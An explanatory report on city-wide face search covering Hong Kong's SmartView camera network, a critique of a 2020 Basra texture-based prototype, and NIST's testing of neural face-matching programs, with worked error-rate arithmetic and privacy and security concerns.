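# City-wide cameras and face search: security risks, privacy risks and errors

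## How a city searches its cameras for a face

Face search compares one face image with many stored ones to find the same person. Police forces run it on photographs and recorded video, and some now also run it on live video from street cameras. The everyday term, facial recognition, also covers the check a phone makes to confirm that its owner is unlocking it. That check takes one comparison, but a city that searches its cameras may make billions a day, so errors too rare to matter on a phone become routine.

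Hong Kong has one of the newest such systems. On 16 November 2026 its police switched on face matching in SmartView, a camera network they have been building since 2024, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Blick, *À Hong Kong, l'IA scrute les visages dans l'espace public* (2026). The network has more than 10,000 cameras, and The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) reports a target of about 60,000 by 2028, roughly one for every 125 residents.

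### From the lamppost to the officer

When a man wanted by police for burglary walks past a street camera, it films him along with everyone else on the pavement. In Hong Kong, the camera may be mounted on a lamppost, a government building or a police vehicle, according to the Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page.

A program searches the video for faces, a step called detection, and cuts out each one it finds. It may miss a face that is tiny in the frame, turned away or behind a mask, or the image may be too poor for later steps to use. 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily) reported in *警務處處長周一鳴：銳眼計劃下周一啟動人面識別功能* (2026) that Hong Kong's police commissioner, Joe Chow, said his force could cope with disguises and would not publish the system's technical details. If those details include error rates, nobody outside the force can check his claim about disguises.

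Next the program uses a neural network to turn the man's face into a template, a list of numbers. The network has trained on so many photographs that two pictures of the same person usually produce similar lists. The man's face is the probe, and the stored faces that the program compares with it are the gallery. For each face in the gallery, the program computes a similarity score, which measures how alike its template and the probe's are.

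The score measures how alike two faces look, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that both pictures show the same man. In any large gallery, somebody will get the highest score even if the man himself is not there. The police therefore need a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. When the search runs on people as they pass, that report is called an alert. When it runs later, the usual result is a candidate list, which ranks the gallery faces by score. Some police systems apply no threshold to this list, so they always return candidates.

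An officer then checks the program's match. The Hong Kong police told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that only a small number of trained officers may use face matching, and that a supervisor must approve each use. Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, adds that the force will log every operation and that officers will use other investigative methods before deciding what to do. The officer's check is useful but weaker than it sounds, because the program picks out whoever looks most like the man. If it picks the wrong person, the officer has to tell apart two people who resemble each other.

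If the officer accepts the match, the police may stop the man in the street or treat the name as a lead in an investigation. Finally, the police delete the data or keep it. Hong Kong's police say they keep footage for at most 31 days and facial recognition data for at most 180 days.

### Searching now and searching later

Live facial recognition compares the face of every person who passes a camera (the probe) with a watchlist, which is a gallery of people the police are looking for. In RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025), a Hong Kong police representative said that officers enter the features of a suspect or a high-risk missing person, and the system alerts them if any camera captures that person.

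Retrospective search runs later, on a photo or recorded footage. It can identify an unknown person or find where a known person has been. To identify an unknown burglar, for example, the police compare the burglar's picture with a gallery of named people, such as arrest photographs. To find where a known person has been, they use that person's photograph as the probe and faces from the footage as the gallery, so the system must compute templates for everyone the cameras filmed in the chosen places and hours. Hong Kong's police have described a search of this kind, in which officers enter a suspect's facial features and look through specified clips, cameras or periods, according to a digest of local press reports by the anoni.net community (2026), *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*.

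The 180 days for which the police keep the data matter more than the 31 for which they keep the video. According to press reports in the digest, the data lets the police establish when and where a person appeared, and on which camera, even after they have deleted the video. Some of those reports describe the data as records of times and places, while another says it includes photographs of faces. The Chinese edition, *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), points out that the press reports leave open whether the data covers everybody who walked past or only the people the police searched for. If it covers everybody, an officer could pick any resident and look up half a year of their movements. The police defend the longer period by saying that the data takes up little storage and that some of the crimes they investigate happened six months or a year earlier.

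### Two errors and one threshold

A face search can return the wrong person or fail to return the right one. Testers measure the first error in two ways. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone. Testers measure the second error with the false negative identification rate, the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them.

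In a made-up example, 10,000 people pass a camera in a day, ten of them are on a watchlist of 1,000 people, and the false match rate is one in a million. A phone with that rate would unlock for a stranger about once in a million tries. The street system compares each passer-by with all 1,000 faces on the watchlist, so about one in 1,000 people who are not on the list sets off a false alert, or about ten people that day. If the system also misses one of the ten wanted people, the police get about 19 alerts, of which about ten are wrong.

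Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but it also causes the police to miss some of the people they want, because a poor picture of the right person often scores no higher than a good picture of a lookalike. Lowering the threshold has the reverse effect. Only a better program or better pictures can reduce both errors at once.

| Setting (invented figures; 10,000 passers-by, ten of them wanted) | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False alerts |
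|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, watchlist of 1,000 | 9 | 1 | about 10 |
| Higher threshold, watchlist of 1,000 | 7 | 3 | about 1 |
| Lower threshold, watchlist of 10,000 | 9 | 1 | about 100 |

The last row shows that a longer watchlist produces more false alerts even with the same program. Adding cameras also produces more. If 60,000 cameras each saw 1,000 faces a day and checked them all against the list of 1,000, the lower threshold would produce about 60,000 false alerts daily, far more than any police force could investigate. Real rates also vary with the light, the camera angle and the people being filmed, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

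Officers quoted in the anoni.net digest said that Hong Kong's police have too few computing resources to run face matching on every camera, but can direct it to particular cameras for round-the-clock analysis when they need to. In one report, a senior superintendent denies that the system would operate round the clock, while others quote the same officer as saying that it can run 24 hours a day. The digest's guess is that the system does not routinely match faces across all cameras, but can match continuously once an officer of inspector rank or above has approved a use. That reading fits all the statements. Limiting the matching this way would reduce false alerts, but the police would decide the scale of the searching and could change it without installing new cameras.

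### Hong Kong's 60,000 cameras

SmartView grew quickly. In February 2024 the then police commissioner, Raymond Siu, called a plan for 2,000 cameras "relatively not enough" and would not rule out face recognition, according to HKFP's *2000 new CCTV cameras not enough says Hong Kong police chief* (2024). That July the pilot had 15 cameras, and the security minister, Chris Tang, told Ma (2024), in *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition*, that adding the technology was "a natural trend". By the end of 2025 the police had installed about 5,000 cameras of their own and connected about 6,000 belonging to other departments and organisations, according to a government funding paper, the Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme* (2026). Between 2028 and 2031, a third phase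 would add about 6,500 cameras to the planned 60,000.

The paper's main argument for the network is that it would save investigators work. To follow a suspect through a district, an investigator has had to contact one department after another, view each one's footage and piece the route together by hand. With the cameras in one system, officers can search them directly, and software can reduce the time spent viewing footage. In The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network*, Siu's successor, Chow, said "the more cameras, the better" and confirmed that the city was aiming for the density of mainland cities, where cameras stand almost every two steps.

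The system will cost HK$4.07 billion in one-off spending up to 2031–32. Running costs start at HK$73 million a year and reach HK$243 million from 2036–37. The government counts HK$19.7 million a year in saved staff time, but does not include a money value for crimes prevented or solved in its tables. Lawmakers worried about the expense and that the software might soon be out of date. The government answered that the system's value should not be "purely measured in monetary terms", according to TVB News' *LegCo approves $4.06bn for expanded "SmartView" surveillance network* (2026). The finance committee approved the money in March 2026.

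Police credited SmartView with helping to detect 899 cases by January 2026, and with 2,192 cases and 2,831 arrests by the end of October. The cases include murders and robberies. All of them predate the launch of face matching in November, so they are evidence that the cameras help, and perhaps the number-plate reading that SmartView already had, but they are hardly evidence for face search. The figures also don't show how many of the cases detectives would have solved without the network.

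In an October 2026 trial of face search, police entered a photo of a person in their eighties who had gone missing from a care home, and found them within an hour and a half of their being reported missing. Finding missing people is the most appealing use of the technology, and relatives can consent to it by supplying the photo. However, the trial is evidence of only one success, and there is no count of the searches that failed.

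### Four kinds of harm

The most familiar harm is identifying the wrong person, and how bad this is depends on what the police do next. A false alert in the street may delay someone for a few minutes and embarrass them, if the officers check properly. A false name at the top of a candidate list can lead to an arrest days later, by officers who never saw the original footage and treat the match as certain.

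Greater accuracy would help with that, but it would not protect people whom the police had no proper reason to look for. In those cases a better program makes matters worse, because it is more likely to find the person. This is a concern in Hong Kong, where the police page on SmartView lists "safeguarding national security" as the first of the network's purposes. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020, after mass protests in 2019. *Hong Kong gets more cameras sparking fears of repression*, published by Biometric Update in October 2024, reports that authorities have used the law against activists, journalists and political opponents. It also quotes Normann Witzleb, a data protection scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who noted that the authorities had not explained in detail how they would use face recognition. They have since said that before officers view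 footage, they must show that the case needs SmartView and that the cameras and hours fit the inquiry, and that a supervisor must approve each face search. All of these checks on individual searches take place inside the force.

Uses can also expand beyond those first approved. In October 2025 Tang told lawmakers that the technology then used to read licence plates and monitor crowds would "naturally be applied to people" (The Star, *HK to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition*, 2025). A year later he said that the police were close to connecting the cameras of private shopping malls, perhaps with live feeds in high-crime areas, and that it might not be necessary to tell the public which cameras were connected. 周砚之 (Zhou Yanzhi, 2026) writes in *香港要把商场摄像头接进警方系统，下一步是人脸识别* that this changes what a camera is, because one installed by a property company for its own security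 becomes part of a police network.

Hong Kong's privacy regulator had advised in general guidance that the public does not normally expect cameras to identify faces or track individuals, and that anyone who uses them this way needs a strong justification. The police say that the mall connections are lawful and that the regulator raised no objection. The government announced most of these steps in advance, and the funding paper sent to legislators mentioned both private cameras and the early identification of wanted people. But the police let mall owners decide whether to put up a SmartView notice, so the expansion can still surprise people who walk into a mall without one.

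Finally, an outsider may get into the cameras or the stored faces. Every department, railway station and mall that joins a network brings its own equipment and staff with access, and an intruder needs only one way in. Live pictures would show the intruder where people are. Theft of stored face templates would be a longer-lasting problem, because people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Hong Kong's police have hired an independent consultancy to audit SmartView's security. They also chose to negotiate directly with a supplier for the next phases, citing geopolitical risk and supply-chain security.

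## A 2020 prototype from Basra that matched faces by texture

Hong Kong's police will not publish the technical details of their face matching, so outsiders can describe it only in general terms. A much smaller system from the University of Basrah in Iraq is described in enough detail to work through by hand, apart from a few gaps. In *Smart City Security*, Rashid, Yassin and colleagues (2020) proposed a face search that police could use to identify wanted criminals and retrieve their documents. They ran it on a laptop with pictures of 27 people. The paper has had little influence. The journal's page listed no citations in November 2026, although counts differ between services.

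### Six phases, from login to passport

The first two phases register and authenticate the police officer. In registration, the officer gives a cloud provider an email address, a username, a password and the address of the police station, and uploads a fingerprint. In authentication, the officer logs in with the username and password, and the provider sends a one-time token to the officer's email or phone. The officer extracts a key from the token, types it in, and uploads the fingerprint again from a file on a memory stick or phone. If the fingerprint matches the stored one, the provider gives the officer access to the search and issues a secret key for decrypting pictures.

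The next step is face detection, in which the officer photographs somebody with a connected camera and uploads only the face. In feature extraction, the program reduces that face to five numbers describing its texture, which serve as the template. In the similarity phase, it measures how far the five numbers are from those of every stored face and ranks the gallery from nearest to farthest.

In the retrieval phase, the provider sends the officer the three nearest pictures, which the officer decrypts and looks through. Once the officer picks one, the city's servers send back that person's documents. In the test gallery these were a passport, an identity card, a driving licence, a certificate and a work ID.

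The system has no threshold, so it returns three faces even when the person in the photograph is not in the gallery. An officer who picks the most likely of the three then receives a stranger's passport.

### Counting neighbouring grey levels

Texture here means the way brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The program splits a colour photograph into its red, green and blue channels and sorts the brightness in each into eight levels. It then counts how often each pair of levels occurs side by side and records the counts in a table called a grey-level co-occurrence matrix. With eight levels the table has only 64 cells, so the roughly 36,000 side-by-side pairs in a photograph of 180 by 200 pixels fill it well. The usual 256 levels would give 65,536 cells, most of them empty.

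*GLCM Texture* (Hall-Beyer, 2017), a tutorial for students of satellite images, has a worked example that uses a picture of 4 by 4 pixels with four grey levels, from 0 (darkest) to 3. The picture is on the left below, and its matrix is on the right.

```
Image A          Matrix of image A
                      0  1  2  3
0 0 1 1          0    4  2  1  0
0 0 1 1          1    2  4  0  0
0 2 2 2          2    1  0  6  1
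2 2 3 3          3    0  0  1  2
```

The picture has three side-by-side pairs in each row, 12 in all. Hall-Beyer counts each pair in both directions, so the matrix adds up to 24. The 6 in the matrix, for example, comes from the three places where a 2 sits beside another 2. Dividing every cell by 24 gives P(i, j), the share of pairs in which level i sits beside level j.

Rashid and colleagues name their five measures but give no formulas, so the formulas below are Hall-Beyer's. Each sums over all the cells of the matrix. Image B is a second made-up picture with rows 0 0 0 1, 0 1 1 1, 2 2 2 3 and 2 3 3 3.

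| Measure | What to add up over all cells | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | (i − j)² × P(i, j) | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| Dissimilarity | the gap between i and j, ignoring its sign, × P(i, j) | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| Homogeneity | P(i, j) ÷ (1 + (i − j)²) | 0.808 | 0.833 |
| Energy | P(i, j)², then take the square root of the total | 0.382 | 0.373 |
| Entropy | −P(i, j) × ln P(i, j), skipping empty cells | 2.095 | 2.023 |

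In image A, 16 of the 24 pairs have equal levels, six differ by one level and two differ by two. Contrast is therefore (6 × 1 + 2 × 4) ÷ 24, or 0.583, and dissimilarity is (6 × 1 + 2 × 2) ÷ 24, or 0.417. Homogeneity, which gives the most weight to pairs with equal levels, is (16 + 6 ÷ 2 + 2 ÷ 5) ÷ 24, or 0.808.

Energy and entropy measure how far a few kinds of pair dominate the picture, regardless of how much the pixels in each pair differ. The squares of the counts in image A add up to 84, so its energy is the square root of 84 ÷ 24², or 0.382. For entropy, the matrix has one cell of 6, two of 4, three of 2 and four of 1, which contribute 0.347, 0.597, 0.621 and 0.530, for a total of 2.095. An orderly picture has high energy and low entropy.

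### From five numbers to a distance

The program compares two faces using a single figure for how far apart their five numbers are. Rashid and colleagues call this figure D(i, j) but do not define it. *Texture features extraction based on GLCM for face retrieval system* (Alazawi, Shati and Abbas, 2019) describes a very similar system from Baghdad that uses squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. For images A and B this gives 0.0625 + 0.0069 + 0.0006 + 0.0001 + 0.0052, or about 0.075, whereas two identical pictures would give zero.

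Contrast supplies more than four-fifths of that total, because it varies over a wider range than most of the other measures. Mahalanobis distance, a generalisation of Euclidean distance, would correct for this because it allows for how widely each measure varies and how far the measures rise and fall together. According to Alazawi and colleagues, U. D. Dixit and M. S. Shirdhonkar used it in a 2018 face search for scanned documents, one of the two earlier systems that Rashid and colleagues compare with their own.

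The choice of distance matters because a different one can put a different face at the top of the list. Rashid and colleagues also take one of their five numbers from the red matrix, one from the green and three from the blue, but don't say which measure each one is. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to guess both the distance and the five measures.

### What 97.6 per cent precision means

Rashid and colleagues tested the scheme on 810 photographs from a public collection called face94, 30 of each of 27 people. They reported an average precision of 97.6 per cent and an average recall of 6.3 per cent, and concluded that the scheme would help police catch criminals.

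Precision is the share of returned pictures that show the right person, and recall is the share of that person's pictures in the gallery that the system returns. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of pictures returned as a share of the number that should have been returned. With recall of 6.3 per cent and precision of 97.6 per cent, that share is about 6.5 per cent, or about two pictures out of 30.

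The lists were short by design, since the averages cover lists of one, two and three pictures. Even a perfect system would have reached an average recall of only 6.7 per cent with such lists, so the low recall doesn't show that the system failed. The high precision is not remarkable either. Mehmood, Ullah and colleagues (2019) found in *Efficient Image Recognition and Retrieval on IoT-Assisted Energy-Constrained Platforms* that every method they tried had high precision at low recall, because the first few pictures on a list are the most similar ones.

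The comparison with earlier work has the same weakness. Rashid and colleagues set their 97.6 per cent against the 82.7 per cent that Dixit and Shirdhonkar achieved in 2018, but the older system returned 20 pictures per search and had a recall of 26.2 per cent. On the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, the older system scores 36.0 and the newer one 11.8. The F-measure favours long lists, so only a test with lists of equal length would settle which system is better. Rashid and colleagues do have a practical reason to keep lists short, because an officer can check three faces much faster than 20.

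Precision was 100 per cent when the prototype returned one picture, 98 per cent for two and 95 per cent for three. This means that the second picture showed the right person about 96 per cent of the time and the third about 89 per cent, even though the gallery still held at least 28 pictures of that person and only 26 other people.

Even the perfect score for first place may be automatic. All 810 photographs went into the gallery, and Rashid and colleagues do not say where their probes came from. If the probes came from the same 810, each probe's nearest match was itself, at a distance of zero.

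As far as the reported figures show, every search was for someone in the gallery. The test therefore could not measure the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return a match. Without a threshold, that rate would be 100 per cent, because every search would return a match.

### Students in front of a green screen

Libor Spacek made the face94 collection by photographing mostly first-year university students, aged 18 to 20, under artificial light. Each person sat at about the same distance from the camera, in front of a plain green background, and spoke while the camera took 20 pictures, hardly turning their head. Two pictures of the same person therefore share the light, the hairstyle and the distance, and differ mainly in the position of the mouth.

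A wanted man on a street may be walking, looking down and half in shadow, and the police may have only an old arrest photograph to compare him with. Spacek lists face94 as the easiest set in his collection, and some of the harder ones come a little closer to these conditions. In faces96, people step towards the camera in front of glossy posters, so the size of the face and the light on it change. Rashid and colleagues report no results on these harder sets. They also do not explain why their set has 30 pictures of each person when Spacek's sets have 20.

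### Too few numbers for a city

The five measures give only about two separate facts about a face. The European Space Agency's help page *Grey Level Co-occurance Matrix* puts contrast, dissimilarity and homogeneity in one group and the measures of orderliness in another. In a satellite image that Hall-Beyer analysed, homogeneity had a correlation of −0.95 with dissimilarity, so either one nearly determines the other.

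Alazawi and colleagues printed measures for ten faces, which give a rough estimate of how many people contrast and entropy could tell apart. Contrast runs from 0.88 to 1.24 and entropy from 1.99 to 2.28. Their system matched another picture to one of the ten, and the two pictures differed by about 0.01 on each measure. If differences that small are noise, contrast has about 36 distinguishable values and entropy about 26, which makes some 940 combinations. In a city of 7.5 million, the size of Hong Kong, about 8,000 residents would share each combination. Alazawi and colleagues chose ten similar faces, so a whole population would spread more widely. But even if both ranges were ten times as wide, about 80 people would share each combination.

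The matrix also discards the layout of the face. Reordering the rows of image A in any way leaves every side-by-side pair intact, so all five numbers stay the same. A program that counted only these pairs could not tell a face from the same face with its mouth above its eyes. Counting vertical pairs as well would catch most of these rearrangements, but the matrix would still not record where on the face any pair came from.

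Changes in light cause the opposite problem, making one person look like two. If harsher light doubled every difference between neighbouring grey levels, the contrast number would quadruple. Hall-Beyer warns that texture values do not carry over from one situation to another and are mainly useful for comparing parts of the same image, but a city's face search has to compare a street picture with a photograph taken by another camera on another day.

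Speed may be another obstacle. Building the gallery took 12 seconds for ten people and 119 seconds for 27, about ten times as long for less than three times as many people. The program rather than the method may be the cause, but Rashid and colleagues left real-time operation for future work.

### What the word "secure" covers

Rashid and colleagues call their scheme secure because only a registered officer can open the search and the pictures are encrypted. They conclude that it can resist spyware and attackers who intercept messages, but they report no test of either. The login requires a password, a one-time token and a fingerprint, which is stronger than a password alone. However, the fingerprint is a file that a thief could copy, and an officer's phone may hold both that file and the message with the token. Spyware on the officer's computer could also copy each picture once the officer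 had decrypted it.

The login addresses only part of one of the four kinds of harm in a city-wide face search, a break-in by an outsider. It does not stop a dishonest employee of the cloud provider or an attack on the servers that hold the passports, although encrypted pictures would be less useful to a thief. The five numbers would be worth little to anyone, unlike the templates that modern systems store.

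The system does not address the other three harms. It can still name the wrong person. It also lets a registered officer photograph a neighbour or a demonstrator and receive their identity papers, because it requires no reason or supervisor's approval and keeps no log. Hong Kong's police have at least promised approval and logs. Nothing limits what a force might later use the search for. Rashid and colleagues present it as a way to find wanted criminals, but a gallery built from passports, driving licences and work IDs would cover the whole city from the start, because ordinary residents have these papers.

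### Hand-designed features and what replaced them

The texture measures come from Haralick, Dinstein and Shanmugam (1973), who devised them to sort images into types. Their method correctly identified 89 per cent of microscope photographs, 82 per cent of aerial photographs and 83 per cent of satellite images, but telling a few types of rock or land apart is far easier than telling people apart. Researchers later designed features specifically for faces. Eigenfaces, which Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland popularised in 1991, describe a face as an average face plus different amounts of standard variations. Local binary patterns record whether each pixel is darker or brighter than its neighbours. Face programs count these patterns separately in each block of the picture, which preserves the rough layout that is missing from the Basra prototype's five numbers.

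By 2020 neural networks, which learn their own features from photographs, had already replaced all of these in serious face search. Mehmood and colleagues compared the two approaches on 900 photographs of their laboratory's members, taken indoors and outdoors. Their neural network had a mean average precision, which averages precision over the ranked results of many searches, of 85.4 per cent, against 77.3 for the best hand-designed features and 72.5 for local binary patterns. Rashid and colleagues discuss several neural systems in their survey of earlier work but still used texture, as did Kumar, Wagan and colleagues (2020), who combined the co-occurrence matrix with local binary patterns in *Texture based FACE recognition using GLCM and LBP schemes*. Such features take little computation and need no training photographs, but Mehmood and colleagues had designed their network to be light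 enough for a smartphone.

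## The United States government's test of face search programs

A police force that buys a face search program needs someone other than the seller to measure its errors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, measures these errors in a continuing test that any developer can enter for free. The programs tested are neural networks, which work very differently from the texture measures of the Basra prototype.

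### From a photograph to 512 numbers

Developers keep the details of their programs secret, but the general method is public. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) published one well-known method, *ArcFace*, together with their code.

To align a detected face, the program finds five points (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), then turns and scales the picture so that these points land in nearly the same places every time. The result is a square of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network with 50 or 100 layers converts the square into a template of 512 numbers. The larger network took about 15 milliseconds per face on a 2016 graphics processor.

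Training, rather than a designer, determines what the 512 numbers measure. It uses photographs labelled with the name or number of the person they show. One of the training sets in the ArcFace work had 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. Training gives each person a centre, which is also a list of 512 numbers, and adjusts the centres along with the network. It scales every template and centre to length one, so only the angles between them matter.

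For each photograph, the training computes a loss, a number that it then tries to reduce. Write θy for the angle between the photograph's template and the centre of the right person, and θj for the angle to the centre of some other person j. The ArcFace loss is:

```
                     e^(s · cos(θy + m))
loss = −ln  ───────────────────────────────────────────
             e^(s · cos(θy + m)) + Σ e^(s · cos θj)
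                                  j≠y
```

The scale s is 64 and the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The loss is small when a photograph lies close to the centre for the person it shows and far from other people's centres, so training pulls pictures of one person together and pushes different people apart.

For example, suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from the only rival. Without the margin, the loss is about 0.000000000002, so the network has almost nothing left to learn from this picture. With the margin, the formula treats the 40 degrees as 69, almost as far away as the rival, and the loss is 0.22. Training therefore continues until the photograph is well over 29 degrees closer to its own centre than to any other. Deng and colleagues report that the angle to the right centre falls from around 90 degrees to around 30 during training.

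The margin matters because the people a city searches for were probably not in the training photographs. After training, the developer discards the 85,000 centres and keeps only the network, which must then separate new faces. The exact size of the margin matters less. In one experiment on pairs of pictures with a large age gap, accuracy stayed between 94.93 and 95.15 per cent for margins from 0.4 to 0.55.

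### Comparing one template with millions

The usual similarity score for two such templates is the cosine of the angle between them, which the program calculates by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Identical templates score 1, and templates at right angles score 0. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so their scores are rarely more than 0.1 from zero. Templates of real faces are spread less evenly. Siblings, and people of the same sex, age and ancestry, tend to get similar templates, and most false matches occur among them.

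Comparing one probe with 12 million templates takes about six billion multiplications. A modern processor can do that quickly for one search, but a city's camera system may need to run thousands of searches a second or search far larger galleries. If 10,000 cameras each captured 1,000 faces a day and the police kept a template of each face for 180 days, the gallery would hold 1.8 billion templates and take up about 3.7 terabytes.

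Large systems therefore use an approximate index, which finds the likely nearest templates without checking them all. A common type, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each template to some of its nearest neighbours. The search starts at one template, moves to whichever linked template is closest to the probe, and repeats until no link leads closer. A few sparse upper layers with long-distance links let the search cross the gallery in a few steps before it examines one neighbourhood in detail.

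Another type, product quantisation, makes each template smaller. It might split the 512 numbers into 64 pieces of eight, keep a catalogue of 256 typical patterns for each piece, and store only the catalogue number of the closest pattern. Each template then takes 64 bytes instead of 2,048, and all 1.8 billion would fit in about 115 gigabytes. Both methods can occasionally miss the closest face, so many systems use the index to make a shortlist and then compare the full templates of the faces on it.

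### How NIST runs the test

Developers send NIST a compiled program, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the developers cannot see. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes tests with four kinds of image: 26.6 million posed portraits of 12.3 million people, 200,000 side views, 3.2 million webcam pictures, and 2.5 million pictures by press and amateur photographers. NIST has since added visa and border photographs. The galleries that the programs search usually contain photographs of 1.6 million or 12 million people.

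NIST scores each program in two modes. In investigation mode, the program returns a candidate list of fixed length. In identification mode, it applies a threshold. Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, calls identification mode "lights out" in his slides because a system could act on the answer with nobody checking it. Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026) also describes a hybrid from Clearview AI, an American company that searches photographs gathered from the web. If the first threshold produces nothing, the officer can choose a lower one and try again, which gives weaker protection than a fixed threshold.

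For the false negative identification rate, NIST counts an error when the right person is missing from the first R places on the list or scores below the threshold T. For the false positive identification rate, it searches for people it knows are absent and counts the searches that return at least one face at or above T. In investigation mode, T is zero and this rate is 100 per cent, as it would be for the Basra prototype. A company's success rate in investigation mode therefore does not measure how often its program names a stranger.

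### Nearly perfect on posed photographs

In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its program had come first in every mugshot category, including the gallery of 12 million. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, but reports on earlier rounds do. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found, at a threshold where only 0.1 per cent of searches for people not in the gallery returned a match. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that IDEMIA matched 99.88 per cent correctly in the 12-million mugshot category in early 2023.

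Progress on good photographs may be levelling off. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025) used NIST's results for one-to-one checks to compare the ten best programs from the past three years with the ten best older ones. The error rate had barely changed on mugshots but had fallen by a factor of about 1.5 on visa and border photographs. Klare works for ROC, an American supplier with an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check it against NIST's public tables.

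Some of the remaining errors may not come from flaws in the programs. Grother notes that the highest-scoring "strangers" among 12 million mugshots include people the police had filed under two identities, as well as siblings and twins. About 0.7 per cent of Americans are identical twins, and the programs usually cannot tell them apart.

The results also apply only to the version that NIST tested, so a city that bought its program a decade ago cannot rely on this year's ranking. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that two programs from 2014 failed to match. One of the programs gave the pair a score that 48 per cent of pairs of different people would reach. Programs from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

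### Side views, small faces and people on the move

Accuracy falls when people do not pose. According to the NIST tables that Klare cites, when the best programs searched a gallery of 1.6 million with a side view in investigation mode, they put the right person first about 95 per cent of the time. They therefore missed about one in 20, whereas NEC's program missed about one in 670 posed portraits even with a strict threshold. NIST's 2019 study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, adds that for at least 5 per cent of images the scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones.

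Grother tested the programs on himself by putting his 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searching it with later pictures of his face. The programs ranked him first, with a high score, for a picture taken in full profile and for another with his head pitched by 55 degrees. With the hardest of the remaining pictures, one search did not return him in the top 50, only one program found him at rank 15, and another match ranked first but with a weak score. These results are impressive for a single photograph, but the test covered only one person.

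NIST has a separate test for video, in which people walk past a camera without looking at it. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best program of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage, at the same number of false positives.

| Footage | People in gallery | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
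| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Television and press video | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is large, and it weakens the older objection that face search does not work on street video. The concourse result allows ten false positives in 48 hours of footage. If 10,000 cameras filmed equally busy places all day with the same watchlist of 48,000, they would produce about 50,000 false positives daily. The press video is harder because celebrities often turn away from the camera and the gallery pictures are not posed. In a separate trial with willing subjects and long lenses, programs could recognise people 300 metres away through turbulent air, but accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres.

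Poor pictures cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows a comparison in which a face only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high score against a stranger. Both error rates also rise as a head turns sideways. A threshold that works well on portraits can therefore be too low for street video. Rejecting tiny or sharply turned faces before the search would prevent some of these false matches, but the police would miss more of the people they are looking for.

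### Why a longer watchlist brings in more strangers

Call the false match rate f and the number of people in the gallery N. One comparison with a stranger stays below the threshold with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them stay below it with probability (1 − f)^N. The search therefore returns at least one stranger with probability

```
P = 1 − (1 − f)^N  ≈  f × N   (when f × N is small)
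```

The approximation works because (1 − f)^N expands to 1 − fN plus terms of about (fN)²/2 and smaller, which hardly matter when fN is well below one.

Suppose f is one in a million, the watchlist has 10,000 people, and 50,000 people who are not on it walk past a camera. Each of them has a probability of 0.00995, or about fN = 0.01, of setting off a false alert, so the police should expect about 500 false alerts. To expect only one, f would have to be 1 ÷ (50,000 × 10,000), or two in a billion, which is 500 times lower.

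| Gallery size, with f at one in a million | f × N | Chance that a search returns a stranger | False alerts among 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a phone) | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | about 500 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | about 4,760 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | about 31,600 |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | 99.999% | nearly 50,000 |

In NIST's largest gallery, which holds 12 million people, a false match rate f that is good enough for a phone would return a stranger in practically every search. To hold the false positive identification rate to 0.1 per cent, f would have to be about one in 12 billion. NIST's 2019 demographic study also shows the effect of gallery size on scores. It averaged the scores of 331,254 searches for people who were not in the gallery, using galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million. NIST notes that the larger gallery tends to produce higher scores because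 it contains more people who look similar.

The comparisons are not quite independent, because somebody who resembles one person on a list often resembles several. False matches therefore fall on fewer passers-by, so the number of people who set off an alert can be lower than the estimate from fN but never higher. The value of f is a bigger source of uncertainty, because it has to be the average for the people who actually walk past and the people on the list.

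### Sex, age and region of birth

The error rate varies widely between groups. In one example from 2026, Grother set the threshold so that, overall, one search in 500 would return a stranger. At that threshold, the program mistakenly returned another East Asian woman in one in 16 searches for East Asian women, about 80 times the rate for Eastern European men, which was about one in 1,300.

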